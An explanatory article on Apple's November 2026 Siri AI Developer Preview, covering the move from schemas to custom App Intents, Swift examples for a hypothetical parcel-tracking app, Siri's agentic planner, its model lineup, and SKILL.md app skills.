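# Apple's opening of Siri AI to all apps and its strategy for an assistant that acts

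## What Apple opened to developers in November 2026

Siri AI is the assistant Apple builds into the iPhone, iPad, Mac and several of its other devices. A person speaks or types a request in ordinary words, and Siri AI answers it or carries it out. Apple released it in September 2026, labelled as a beta, as a rebuilt version of Siri, which it introduced in 2011. At first Siri AI worked with Apple's apps and a limited range of others. On 3 November 2026 Apple invited the developers of all other apps to connect theirs through a test programme called the Siri AI Developer Preview.

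Until the day Apple opened Siri AI to all apps, the assistant accepted only content and actions that matched a schema, a template Apple had written for a common task. Apple grouped these schemas into domains such as mail and photos, and none of the domains covered hiking trails. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer pointed out that the new Siri therefore could not work with Apple's own sample hiking app, whose code Apple publishes to teach developers how to describe their own types of data. Users of the app could not ask Siri to compare two trails or pick one, and the app's maker had no supported way to change that. The developer on the forum added that most apps with unusual data were in the same position.

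Apple has now dropped the condition. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's announcement that Siri AI "carries out any custom action you've built" and can bring up any item in the Spotlight semantic index, the system's searchable store of personal and app content, whether or not the item fits a schema. The hiking app's developer can therefore declare trails and route comparisons in the app's own terms. Apple also introduced app skills, written instructions that Siri follows to combine several actions for a longer request. Tsai also collects developers' reactions. Jordan Morgan had resented squeezing apps "into boxes Apple picked", and Greg Pierce had not expected the change before Apple's next developer conference, WWDC, normally held in June.

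An action is one thing an app can do on request, such as tracking a parcel or starting a playlist. Apps declare their actions and content through App Intents, a programming framework that Apple, in a training session for developers, calls "a structured way to describe what your app can do". A simple assistant matches a request to one action and runs it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Suppose a traveller wants to tell a friend when their flight lands. With a simple assistant, the traveller must look up the time and dictate the message. An agent can search the traveller's mail for the booking, find a later message from the airline changing the flight time, and draft the text with the new time. App skills describe a sequence of several actions, so they only make sense for an agent. The preview therefore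 extends Siri to more apps and is also a step from assistant towards agent.

### From SiriKit to Siri AI

Apple was the first company to introduce a voice assistant, in 2011, and App Developer Magazine's *It's time for more Siri openness in the Apple ecosystem* argues that it wasted its lead, partly by locking developers out. Siri had no public interface for outside apps until 2016, when Apple released SiriKit with iOS 10. *Apple Opens Siri to Third-Party Developers With iOS 10* (2016) reports that SiriKit covered messaging, payment, internet-calling and ride-hailing apps, so a person could say "WeChat Kevin and tell him I'll be late". Apple fixed the types of request and the form of each one in advance, and some apps, such as recipe apps, did not fit any of them.

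*App Intents Are Apple's New API to Your App* describes how Apple then gradually loosened its restrictions. In 2018, Siri Shortcuts let any app offer an action that Siri might suggest. In 2019, apps became able to handle such requests themselves, without handing the screen over to Siri. App Intents arrived with iOS 16 in 2022 and replaced SiriKit's older system for new development. With iOS 18 in 2024, Apple began routing Siri requests through App Intents wherever it could.

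In June 2024, Apple also promised a personalised Siri that would draw on the user's own messages and appointments (Apple's term is personal context), use whatever was on the display (onscreen awareness), and take actions inside apps. It did not arrive on time. AppleInsider's *Developers can begin work on an app intent system* reported that users who installed iOS 18.1 for the new AI features found little different about Siri beyond a glowing animation. It also reported that the test versions of iOS 18.2 let developers start making their apps' onscreen content available to the unreleased Siri. A year later, when developers were adapting their apps to iOS 26 (Apple had skipped from 18 to numbering by year), 9to5Mac quoted a note in Apple's documentation that still listed all three abilities as "in development".

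This history is a reason to treat the news of November 2026 with some caution. In 2024, Apple invited developers to test a connection to Siri nearly two years before customers got the version of Siri it was meant for. The current preview differs because developers are connecting their apps to an assistant that people already have on their phones.

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026, at WWDC. Engadget's *The first iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27 developer betas are available now* (2026) described it as the "oft-delayed revamp" that Apple had been promising since 2024. Developers could try it the same day. According to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026), Apple planned to release public test versions in July and the finished version in the autumn, and to add Apple Watch support later in testing. Apple (2026) also announced a separate Siri app,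 where people can return to past conversations and continue them on another device.

Siri first retrieved data from another company's app in the third test version of iOS 27, in early July. Lovejoy reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that two Tesla owners could ask Siri how much charge their cars had left. Siri asked for permission, then fetched the figure from Tessie, a third-party app for Tesla cars. Another tester got the same result with the Ford app. Tesla's own app did not work, nor did an attempt by a colleague of Lovejoy's with a different electric car. The difference between Tessie and Tesla's app suggests that the outcome depended on what each app had made available to the system. These few informal trials all involved reading one number, and none had Siri change anything in the car.

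Apple released iOS 27 to the public in September. Tsai's blog reported the assistant's release on 23 September under the heading "Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)". On 26 October, the 27.2 updates added support for five languages besides English. The Developer Preview arrived on 3 November in the first beta of iOS 27.3. MacRumors' *Everything New in the iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) calls 27.3 the biggest update to iOS 27 since its launch.

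### The terms of the preview

A developer beta is a test version of an operating system that Apple gives to registered developers ahead of the public, so that they can adapt their apps and report faults. Volunteers can usually install a public beta soon afterwards. A release candidate comes near the end of testing and becomes the finished version unless someone finds a serious problem.

The Siri AI Developer Preview is part of the 27.3 betas of iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS. It works only in development-signed builds, which developers install on their own test devices, and in builds they send through Apple's TestFlight service to internal testers, who belong to the developer's own team. App Store versions of apps cannot use it yet.

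| Stage | Who it reaches | Date | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI in iOS 27, with apps that fit Apple's schemas | The public, where Siri AI is available | September 2026 | Released, as a beta |
| Developer Preview, open to any app | Developers and their internal testers | 3 November 2026 | Running |
| iOS 27.3, with more actions in Apple's own apps | The public, where Siri AI is available | December 2026 | In testing, no day announced |
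| App Store submissions that use the new connection | Developers | Spring 2027 | Announced, no day given |
| The new connections in outside apps | Customers | "In a few months", as of November | Announced, no day given |

The last two rows appear slightly inconsistent. *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* (Quintet, 2026) reports both promises from Apple's announcement, and *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Apple has not set a specific date for either. Customers get their apps from the App Store, which will not accept these versions before spring. "A few months" must therefore mean spring 2027 at the earliest, unless Apple lets selected partners in early, which it has not announced.

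Apple has also not yet published the terms of use and policies for what it calls Siri AI experiences. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) therefore describes the current stage as testing and preparation. Developers who start now can find out whether Siri picks the right action, but not which rules the finished product will have to meet. Some requests that run on Apple's servers count towards daily limits, and Apple has not named a price for the expanded access it intends to sell.

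### What Apple's own apps received first

Apple added the new capabilities to fifteen of its own apps at the same time: Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Photos, Music, Safari, Maps, Weather, Shortcuts, Finder, Files and Preview. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI Gets More Capable in iOS 27.3* (2026), Siri can unsubscribe the user from a mailing list in Mail or recall an email they have just sent. Apple's own examples include finding a coffee shop the user visited last week and archiving every file they have not opened for more than a year. Archiving the files is more demanding because Siri has to find those that meet a condition and then change them, possibly hundreds at once. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) also lists message scheduling, playlists and the management of Safari's tabs and history.

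These fifteen apps will be the first part of the November news to reach people outside Apple's testing programmes. Developers can also compare their own work with them. Apple suggests that people find the new actions by asking Siri what it can do in each app.

Apple has since released two more betas. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the second, in mid-November, let Siri use Health app data and read a whole web page instead of only the visible part. The third, released on 30 November, added a schema domain for video apps, so Apple is still writing templates even though developers no longer depend on them. Apple also began testing Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2, a small smart speaker, and fixed a bug that had let Siri show protected app content without the required passcode or face scan.

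Apple gave no new date for outside apps with either beta. As of 4 December, it had said only that iOS 27.3 would appear that month, and there was no release candidate. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) puts the release between about 11 and 14 December, a reasonable extrapolation from the equivalent updates of the last three years, which all came out on the 11th or 12th.

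### Why Siri does not yet work with every app

Headlines about "every app" are accurate in that any developer may now build and test a connection to Siri, whatever the app does. But for Siri to do anything useful in an app, the developer has to declare the actions, test them and, from the spring, submit a new version to the App Store. Some will not bother, and others may prefer that customers keep opening the app. Those who take part have to choose which actions to include. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), a summary of a podcast discussion, mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app, which is ample for a parcel tracker but would require the maker of a large photo editor to leave some out.

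To use Siri AI, people need a device that can run Apple Intelligence, Apple's wider set of AI features, and is set to English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese or Spanish. Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese will be added later. Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI. It is not available on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the European Union, and the version of Apple Intelligence that iOS 27.3 brings to China does not include it. Tsai's title puts "All" in quotation marks, which these limits justify. Rui Carmo, a blogger in the EU whom Tsai quotes, found the announcement "vaguely insulting" because it welcomed all developers to an assistant that Carmo saw no hope of using on an iPhone.

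Even on a suitable phone in a supported country, the owner has to turn Siri AI on. Gizchina reported that a tester of the third beta noticed the old Siri now suggests switching to the new one when it fails to understand a request. Apple evidently added this because many owners have not turned Siri AI on.

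## How an app describes its actions and content to Siri

Siri AI uses an app by running pieces of its code that the developer has chosen and described for it, rather than by finding and tapping buttons as a person does. Apple calls each described action an app intent, and each described kind of content an app entity. In a hypothetical parcel-tracking app, customers mostly want to know where a parcel is, so the developer starts with one entity, the order, and one intent, "track delivery".

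The developer decides how much of the app to open up to Siri. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* advises focusing on types of data that people recognise. Customers recognise an order, for example, but have no reason to ask Siri about the courier's depot codes, so the developer can leave those out.

### Declaring the action

An app intent has a title and a description, parameters for the information it needs, a method named `perform` that does the work, and a result or an error to report at the end. In simplified Swift, Apple's programming language, "track delivery" looks like this:

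```swift
struct TrackDelivery: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Track Delivery"
    static let description = IntentDescription(
        "Reports where an order is and when it should arrive.")

    @Parameter(title: "Order", description: "The order to look up")
    var order: OrderEntity

    func perform() async throws
        -> some IntentResult & ReturnsValue<OrderEntity> & ProvidesDialog {
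        let latest = try await OrderStore.shared.refresh(order.id)
        return .result(value: latest,
            dialog: "Your \(latest.contents) should arrive \(latest.arrival).")
    }
}
```

`OrderStore` stands for the app's existing code for managing orders, so the intent only gives Siri access to something the app can already do. The `perform` method fetches the latest status from the courier, then returns the updated order and a sentence that Siri can speak or display. The developer can also return a snippet, a small visual panel that might show the van on a map. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs* that developers will be able to customise how these snippets look from iOS 27.3 onwards, much as Apple does for its own apps.

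When the developer builds the app, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a working app) generates the information Siri needs to discover the intent, according to Apple's *App Intents*, the framework's main reference page. Good parameter titles and descriptions help Siri infer the values and units a person means, Apple's engineers said at a question session, according to Gubarenko's notes in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (2026). If the parcel app's developer had written only "Gets status" as the description, Siri would have had little information to distinguish the action from one that checks on a refund.

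Apple recommends a separate intent for each distinct action, with parameters for variations. A music app needs only one intent to play music, whether the person wants a song or an album. The parcel app needs only one to track parcels, whichever courier has them.

Siri can run the intent without bringing the app to the front. The developer can place the code in an extension, a small companion program that generally starts faster than the full app, although the engineers guaranteed no particular speed. An intent running in the background normally has 30 seconds to finish. That is enough to check one delivery, but importing ten years of orders could take longer. Crosley explains in *App Intents in iOS 27* that an intent can now request more time and report its progress while it runs.

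### Declaring the content

An app entity is a lightweight version of something the app already stores. The parcel app may store dozens of facts about each order, but an order's entity needs only an identifier, the properties people care about, some text to display, and a query, which is code that finds particular orders on request.

```swift
struct OrderEntity: IndexedEntity {
    static let typeDisplayRepresentation: TypeDisplayRepresentation = "Order"
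    static let defaultQuery = OrderQuery()

    let id: String
    @Property(indexingKey: \.title) var contents: String
    @Property(title: "Shop") var shop: String
    @Property(title: "Arrival") var arrival: String

    var displayRepresentation: DisplayRepresentation {
        DisplayRepresentation(title: "\(contents)", subtitle: "\(shop)")
    }
}

struct OrderQuery: EntityStringQuery {
    func entities(for identifiers: [String]) async throws -> [OrderEntity] {
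        try await OrderStore.shared.orders(withIDs: identifiers)
    }
    func entities(matching text: String) async throws -> [OrderEntity] {
        try await OrderStore.shared.orders(matching: text)
    }
}
```

The query has two functions. The first fetches an order by its identifier, when the system already has that identifier. The second takes text, such as "kettle", and returns every matching order. The display representation defines what the customer sees, which here is the contents of the parcel with the shop's name underneath.

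For values that come from a short fixed list, Apple provides a simpler type, the app enum. The parcel app could use one for the stages of a delivery: in transit, out for delivery, and delivered. A customer could then ask for every order that is out for delivery, and the app would not have to interpret free text.

### Finding an order by its meaning

A customer whose order reads "Pegasus 41, size 42" will probably ask about "my running shoes". A search for matching text would find nothing. The developer can solve this by adding orders to the Spotlight semantic index, which is the purpose of the word `IndexedEntity` in the code. The indexing key marks the parcel's contents as searchable, and one further line hands the orders over:

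```swift
try await CSSearchableIndex.default().indexAppEntities(orders)
```

Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a training session from June 2026, demonstrates Siri's search with a messaging app. When a user asks for a contact's messages about movies, Siri can find those that mention a film by its title, even if the word "movies" never appears.

Siri can also answer a question from indexed content without running an intent. It can answer "Which shop did the kettle come from?" from the index alone. "When will it arrive?" is riskier, because the courier may have changed the time since the app last updated the index. For content that changes too often, is stored on a server or is too large to index, Apple suggests relying on a text query like the second function above. The app then controls the search completely but gives up matching by meaning.

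The parcel app can combine the two by indexing the contents and the shop, which stay the same, and using `perform` to fetch the arrival time when someone asks. Crosley also notes that in iOS 27 a query can repair an app's index entries when the system requests it.

### Recognising "this one"

People often refer to something on the screen without naming it. A customer looking at an order may ask "Will this one come today?", and Siri has to identify which order "this one" means. The developer makes this possible by attaching the order's entity to the part of the screen that displays it.

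Apple provides two ways to do this. When the screen shows one main item, such as the page for a single order, the developer attaches the order's identifier to a user activity, a record of what the person is currently doing:

```swift
.userActivity("com.example.parcels.order") { activity in
    activity.appEntityIdentifier = EntityIdentifier(for: order)
}
```

When the screen shows several items, as in a list of recent orders, the developer annotates each row with its own entity. Siri can then work out what a customer means by "the last one".

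The customer may want to use the order in another app, for instance to text its details to a flatmate. To allow this, the developer must describe how to export an order in a form that other apps can read, perhaps as a line of text with a tracking link. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes a similar example from Apple, in which a person asks Siri to send their favourite sneakers to their partner in a messaging app. Siri finds the shoes in a shopping app and the partner in Contacts, and the messaging app sends the details. The shopping app's developer does not need to know which messaging app its customers use.

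### What happens when someone asks "where's my parcel?"

Suppose the customer asks this with the parcel app closed. The request does not name the app. In the preview, a custom action becomes available only when something connects its app with the request, and Siri will not search every custom action on the phone for a match. Gubarenko gives four examples of such a connection: the person names the app, the app is on screen, it has an active Live Activity (a panel that follows an event in progress, such as a delivery), or a search has returned one of its entities.

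This makes indexing important. On the day of delivery, a Live Activity may be enough to connect the request with the app. Benjamin Mayo, whom Tsai quotes, gives the similar example of someone who says "change the ride address" during a ride without naming the ride-sharing app. On other days, the connection depends on a search finding one of the parcel app's orders. If the developer has not indexed them, the customer will probably have to open the app or name it.

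Once "track delivery" is available, Siri can choose it based on its description. The intent requires an order, so Siri must then work out which order "my parcel" refers to, a step Apple calls entity resolution. If only one order fits, Siri fills in the parameter and runs `perform`. The intent receives an `OrderEntity`, say the one for the running shoes, rather than the sentence "where's my parcel?". It returns the updated order with the words "Your running shoes should arrive today by four." The developer doesn't have to write code to interpret English or any other language Siri AI supports.

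If the customer is also waiting for a kettle, both orders fit "my parcel". The intent accepts exactly one, so Siri needs to ask which. It can show each order's title and subtitle, and the customer can answer "the kettle". If both parcels contained shoes, the subtitle would have to distinguish them, so the code puts the shop's name there. A customer who already had the kettle's page open could say "this one" and avoid the question.

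The developer could instead let the intent accept several orders, so that Siri can report on both parcels at once. Apple's engineers recommend this design for operations on many items, because Siri then makes one call instead of one per item. Apple's *App Intents updates*, its list of changes to the framework, describes a type for such cases that holds only the identifiers and loads the full entities when the app needs them.

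Some requests contain more than one piece of information, such as "move the kettle to Friday and have them leave it with a neighbour". An intent for changing a delivery could have separate parameters for the order, the day and the instructions, and Siri can fill in all three from that sentence. When several values belong together, the developer can define an entity that Siri creates when the person makes the request. The engineers' example was a flight search, which describes what a person wants and does not exist in the app beforehand.

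Apple suggests testing each of these steps separately. A testing framework first runs the intent with known inputs and without Siri, so a failure there points to the app's own code. The developer can then check the parameters in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations by hand, and check that the orders appear in Spotlight. Whole requests should come last, and the preview includes Siri Evaluations to check whether Siri picks the right action in a given scenario. The parcel app's developer would want to try "has the kettle left the warehouse yet?" as well as the obvious wording.

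### The schema requirement and its end

Before November, Siri AI would not have run the intent in response to an ordinary request, even if the developer had written all of this code, because "Track delivery" is a custom action. Apple's announcement of the preview, which Tsai quotes, uses checking a delivery as an example of a custom action.

A schema defines in advance what an action does and which parameters it takes. The schema for sending a message has parameters for the recipient and the text. The developer connects these to the app's existing code, and Xcode, Apple's programming tool, generates much of the rest. An app that adopts the schema for sending messages must also adopt the one for drafting them, or Xcode won't build it, because Siri may need a draft for the person to confirm. Because Apple knows the structure of every such action, it can make Siri handle them fairly reliably.

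Developers lose flexibility in return. In a Q&A Apple held on its forums, one developer described a search action that let people choose which view the app would show results in. The action no longer compiled with iOS 27, because the search schema now allows only one parameter, the search criteria.

Apple also explained the requirement badly. In its June training session, it told developers to fit both entities and actions to schemas if they want Siri to work with them. But in its introductory documentation, it says that Siri AI works better with intents that support a schema domain, which suggests that other intents also work, though less well. One developer in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* went through Apple's videos and documents and called the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory".

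In *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, another forum thread from June, a developer whose app had contacts, tags and logs of visits asked whether Siri AI would use its custom actions. An Apple engineer recommended App Shortcuts, an older feature that lets Siri run up to ten actions per app through phrases the developer writes in advance. A reply signed by Divya Ravi, a senior iOS engineer, added that these phrases would keep working as before, but that the new natural-language abilities depended on schemas and indexed content. With App Shortcuts, the parcel app could have responded to "Track my delivery in Parcels", but not to "has the kettle left the warehouse yet?" unless its developer had thought of that phrase. Another developer wanted people to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4" but could find no schema for it. In the preview, that request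 is a plain custom intent with a speaker and a number as its parameters.

A participant in the first thread reported that Apple's engineers had repeatedly said in their question sessions that Siri could discover entities that fit no schema but could take only actions that fit one. Discovery without a schema had some precedent, since Apple's list of changes shows that developers had been able to make onscreen content available to Siri this way since June 2025. Yet the November announcement presents Siri's ability to surface any indexed entity as new. Either the released version did less than the engineers expected in June, or the engineers had meant a more limited kind of discovery than developers understood.

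The same participant proposed a workaround in which a developer would build an AI agent into the app and present it to Siri as someone to message. The parcel app's customer would have Siri message the agent to ask where the parcel was, and the agent would look it up. The participant had not tested the idea, which would require the developer to build a second assistant just to work with Siri. Apple's representative suggested a simpler approach for a developer whose app contained plain text, which was to use the schema for creating a note.

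Some developers had lost patience by then. One complained in *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri* that the schemas had barely changed since their release two years earlier, although Apple knew they did not suit most apps.

Jordan Morgan's post on swiftjectivec.com about Apple freeing developers "from domains", which Tsai also quotes, explains the underlying problem better. Apple wanted Siri to understand what apps could do, and a system broad enough for every sort of app. Morgan thought Apple would never achieve both with schemas alone. The speaker controls support this view, because even if Apple had written a schema for them, developers would have kept inventing apps that needed new ones.

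In the preview, developers describe custom actions in their own words instead of using Apple's template. They mark an app intent as a tool, meaning a function that an AI model can call, and Siri chooses among the available tools based on their descriptions. Voorhees compares this to MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which coding assistants such as Claude Code use to work with outside software. Viticci calls the change a major reversal for an update midway through Siri AI's yearly cycle.

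The developer has to mark each intent deliberately, even if it already works as an App Shortcut. Apple's engineers explained that an intent written for a fixed phrase might also respond correctly to an obvious request in free wording, then fail when someone puts it unusually. Requiring developers to opt in encourages them to test first. An app with dozens of well-made intents therefore gains no new tools in Siri AI until its developer updates it, though the engineers described the update as a small change to the code.

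Apple's engineers told developers that a schema is still their best chance of getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already worked to make schemas reliable. A schema also gives an app an advantage when a request names no app. If someone says "send a message to Mary", Siri can choose a messaging app based on what that person has used before. Developers can help by recording the messages people send by hand, so that Siri learns from those too. Custom actions instead depend on a connection such as an open app or a search result. The engineers described no setting that would let a customer make the parcel app the default for questions about deliveries.

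### Choosing which actions to offer

Apple imposes the cap on actions that TWiT mentioned in its podcast summary. Gubarenko and Voorhees both report that Apple's engineers set it at 40 in the November session and that it applies to intents the developer has marked as tools. App Shortcuts have a separate limit of ten actions.

The engineers advised developers to offer only as many tools as people need for meaningful tasks, even if that is fewer than 40, to keep each one focused, and to test whether Siri still selects reliably among them. Adding a rarely used action therefore risks making the common ones harder for Siri to pick. The parcel app might reasonably offer only four actions: track a delivery, add a tracking number, change the delivery day and archive old orders.

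For larger apps, Matthew Cassinelli, a Shortcuts expert who appeared on the podcast *MacBreak Weekly*, suggested treating the menu bar as a list of candidate actions to offer Siri. On a Mac, the menu bar arranges an app's commands under headings such as File and Edit, so most of the list already exists. Many of those commands are easier to use with a mouse than by voice, and Cassinelli advised giving priority to the ones people are likely to want from Siri. *App Intents Is The Foundation For Integrating Apps With Siri* also advertises Cassinelli's paid consulting on App Intents, which is a reason to discount any general encouragement from him to adopt the framework, though developers can try the menu-bar exercise for free.

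Custom actions also need an internet connection in the preview, because Siri processes them through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the device. The parcel app would need a connection anyway to reach the courier, but the requirement is a more serious drawback for an app that people use on hiking trails.

Anders Borum, a developer whom Tsai quotes, was extremely happy with the new system but wanted a way to make an intent visible only to Siri AI. Developers can already make one visible only in Shortcuts by leaving it unmarked. Borum wrote that the same intent often suits both, but not always. Someone building an automation in Shortcuts might want a "Find Orders" action with filters for the shop, the date and the delivery status, while Siri may do better with "Track Delivery", which has a single parameter. If the parcel app's developer writes both,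 people who open Shortcuts will see two overlapping actions and have to work out which one they need.

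## How Siri plans and carries out a request in several steps

Tracking a parcel takes one action, but moving a delivery to Friday and telling a neighbour about it takes at least two, in different apps. Siri has to work out which actions to run, in what order, and whether each one succeeded. Siri AI splits this work between a large language model, which interprets the request and picks the next action, and ordinary software around the model, which gives it information and runs the actions it picks. Developers call such software a harness. Apple calls its own harness the agentic planner in the code of iOS 27.

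### The models and Google's part in them

Apple lists five models in the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, the family behind Apple Intelligence. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | On the device | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | On devices with Apple's most capable chips | Expressive voices, dictation |
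| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most server requests, with an emphasis on speed |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, agentic tool use |

Apple uses the term "agentic tool use" for a model calling one action after another to reach a goal. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told journalists in June that a System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request based on its complexity and how much personal context it needs. Custom actions in the preview always go to the servers, so a request that combines several of them probably reaches AFM 3 Cloud Pro, though the orchestrator may send simpler requests to AFM 3 Cloud.

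Siri uses the larger of the two on-device models, which has 20 billion parameters, at the start and end of a request. According to Apple, the model makes dictation more accurate and gives Siri more expressive voices. Apple's graders preferred the new dictation in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the old in 17.6 percent. Apple's account includes no such figure for spoken requests to Siri, where a misheard name would carry over into every later action. The whole model would take up too much of a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps it in flash storage, alongside the owner's photos and apps, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit each prompt.

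In January, Apple and Google said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple's executives described a narrower role for Google. Federighi said that Apple does not use the Gemini models Google deploys to its customers, the code of Google's app, or Google Search as a source of knowledge. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained its models on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can pass on much of the stronger model's ability without copying the model itself.

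The two accounts are compatible, but they are least clear about AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that matters most for planning. Subramanya described distillation for the four models built for Apple's own chips, and said that this fifth model was similar in quality to the leading Gemini models. Federighi ruled out only the versions of Gemini that Google gives its customers, so a version made for Apple remains possible. In its written account, Apple says that all its models began from a common foundation and that it built them "in collaboration with Google", but it does not mention whether the foundation came from Gemini. Google therefore contributed at least the Gemini outputs and the data centres that host AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple also did its initial training on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

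### From the request to the result

Jordan Morgan makes Elite Hoops, an app for basketball coaches. Before the preview, a coach could tell Siri to add a player, and Siri would ask for missing details such as the player's name and shirt number. To add a player and then open the team's page, someone had to join the two actions by hand in Shortcuts. *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* (Morgan, 2026) says a coach should now be able to ask Siri, in one request, to add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops as a point guard with number 12 and then open that team. Morgan was describing what Apple designed the system to do and did not report testing it.

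Apple's descriptions and the names in the beta's code suggest how the planner would deal with this request.

1. It reads the request. The coach wants two things done, and has supplied the player's name, team, position and number. "That team" refers back to the Tigers.
2. It gathers context. Federighi named the main sources in June: the Spotlight semantic index for personal content, and whatever is on the screen. Here a search should return the app's entity for the Tigers.
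3. It lists candidate actions. The coach has named Elite Hoops, so the actions that Morgan has marked as tools become available.
4. It checks whether an app skill fits, and loads the skill's instructions if one does.
5. It runs an action, in this case the one that creates a player, with Maya's details as the parameters.
6. It reads the result, which may be the new player or an error, for example because someone on the team already wears number 12.
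7. It continues, asks the coach a question, or stops. If Maya is now on the team, the planner goes back to the fifth step and opens the Tigers' page.

The last two steps distinguish the planner from a shortcut. A shortcut runs the sequence its author wrote, and can deal with a problem only if the author foresaw it. The planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. If the coach has an under-12 team and an under-14 team that are both called the Tigers, the planner can ask which one Maya is joining. If number 12 is taken, it can tell the coach and offer another, although Morgan wrote no code for that conversation. The drawback is that, unlike a shortcut, a language model may not do the same thing every time.

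Voorhees reports from Apple's developer sessions that a skill can chain up to 32 tool calls. Few spoken requests need that many, but work on a long list might. A parcel app that could archive only one order per call would reach the limit after 32 orders, which is another reason to follow Apple's advice to let one action accept many items.

Context can also come from earlier in the conversation. In Morgan's example, the coach next asks for the team's "press break" plays, which are plays for getting past a full-court defence, and mentions that the team will run them tonight. The coach then tells Siri to email those notes to Coach Jones. Siri can use the previous exchange to work out which notes the coach means, so the coach need not name the app or list the plays again. Morgan explains that Siri could identify the plays because the coach had just mentioned them, and could not have inferred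 the game plan from Maya's arrival on the roster.

Siri can get both the app and the subject of a request from an event in progress. In the "change the ride address" example that Tsai quotes from Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, the planner can get the app and the ride from the Live Activity, so it can skip a search of the index. It still needs the new address, and it has to determine whether the passenger wants to change the pickup point or the destination. A passenger who is already in the car must mean the destination, and Siri could infer this if the app includes the stage of the ride in the information it shares. Otherwise it has to ask. Mayo expects people to be able to leave out the app's name "in many circumstances". That qualification is sensible because the Live Activity ends with the ride, so a passenger who wants to report a lost umbrella an hour later may have to name the app.

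### How app skills guide the planner

A model may combine an app's actions badly even when it has a good description of each one. Viticci quotes Apple's explanation that Siri has access to what an app has declared but "may need additional guidance" to choose correctly for complex requests. Developers supply that guidance in app skills. Apple suggests that a skill specify which intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to settle ambiguities, and what to avoid.

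A skill is a text file called `SKILL.md`, written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. The parcel app from the previous section might have one for customers who will not be at home:

```markdown
---
name: missed-delivery
description: Help a customer who missed a delivery, or expects
  to miss one, arrange another day.
---
Run Track Delivery first. The courier may already have set
a new day, and the customer may be happy with it.
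```

If more than one order could be the one they mean, ask which.

Use Change Delivery Day only after the customer has chosen
a day. Do not choose one for them.

Never archive an order that has not arrived.
```

The lines between the dashes give the skill's name and description, and the instructions follow. The developer puts the file in a folder named after the skill, inside a Skills Bundle that Xcode adds to the app. The file contains no program code, so someone on the customer service team could write most of it.

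Morgan's sample skill for Elite Hoops shows what kind of knowledge belongs in a skill. A coach may keep a drill in a library and also use it in Tuesday's practice, so the skill includes an instruction for Siri to work out which of the two a comment is about. Another instruction is to add new comments to a coach's existing notes unless the coach asks to replace them. The same action can legitimately be used for either, but replacing the notes would delete the coach's earlier comments.

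Siri first reads only the name and description of each skill, and loads the full instructions when a description fits the request. If a phone has 30 apps with three skills each, and each skill is 500 words long with a 20-word description, loading everything would give the model 45,000 words to process before it handled any request. The descriptions alone total 1,800 words. A shorter text takes less computation to process and contains fewer irrelevant instructions that might mislead the model.

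The approach makes the description the most important line in the file. If the parcel app's developer had written "Help with deliveries", Siri might load the skill whenever someone asked where a parcel was. If the description mentioned only missed deliveries, Siri might not load the skill when a customer said "I'm away on Thursday".

Viticci found four parts of the planner that handle skills in the firmware of the first 27.3 beta. Suppose the customer does say "I'm away on Thursday, can the kettle come another day?" The planner would probably use them in this order:

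| Name in the code | What it does | In the kettle request |
|---|---|---|
| `available_skills` | Lists the names and descriptions of the skills Siri can choose from | Siri sees that `missed-delivery` exists and what it is for |
| `view_skill` | Loads the instructions of one skill | Siri opens `missed-delivery` |
| `activated_skill_instructions` | Holds the loaded instructions for the current turn | The rules about asking first apply while Siri works |
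| `get_skill_response` | Receives the skill's result or a follow-up question | The question "Which day would suit you?" comes back |

A turn is one request and Siri's response to it, so the third entry suggests that Siri may have to load the skill again when the customer answers "Friday", unless the planner carries it over. Names in a beta's firmware are good evidence of what Apple has built but weaker evidence of how the parts work together, and Apple can change them before spring.

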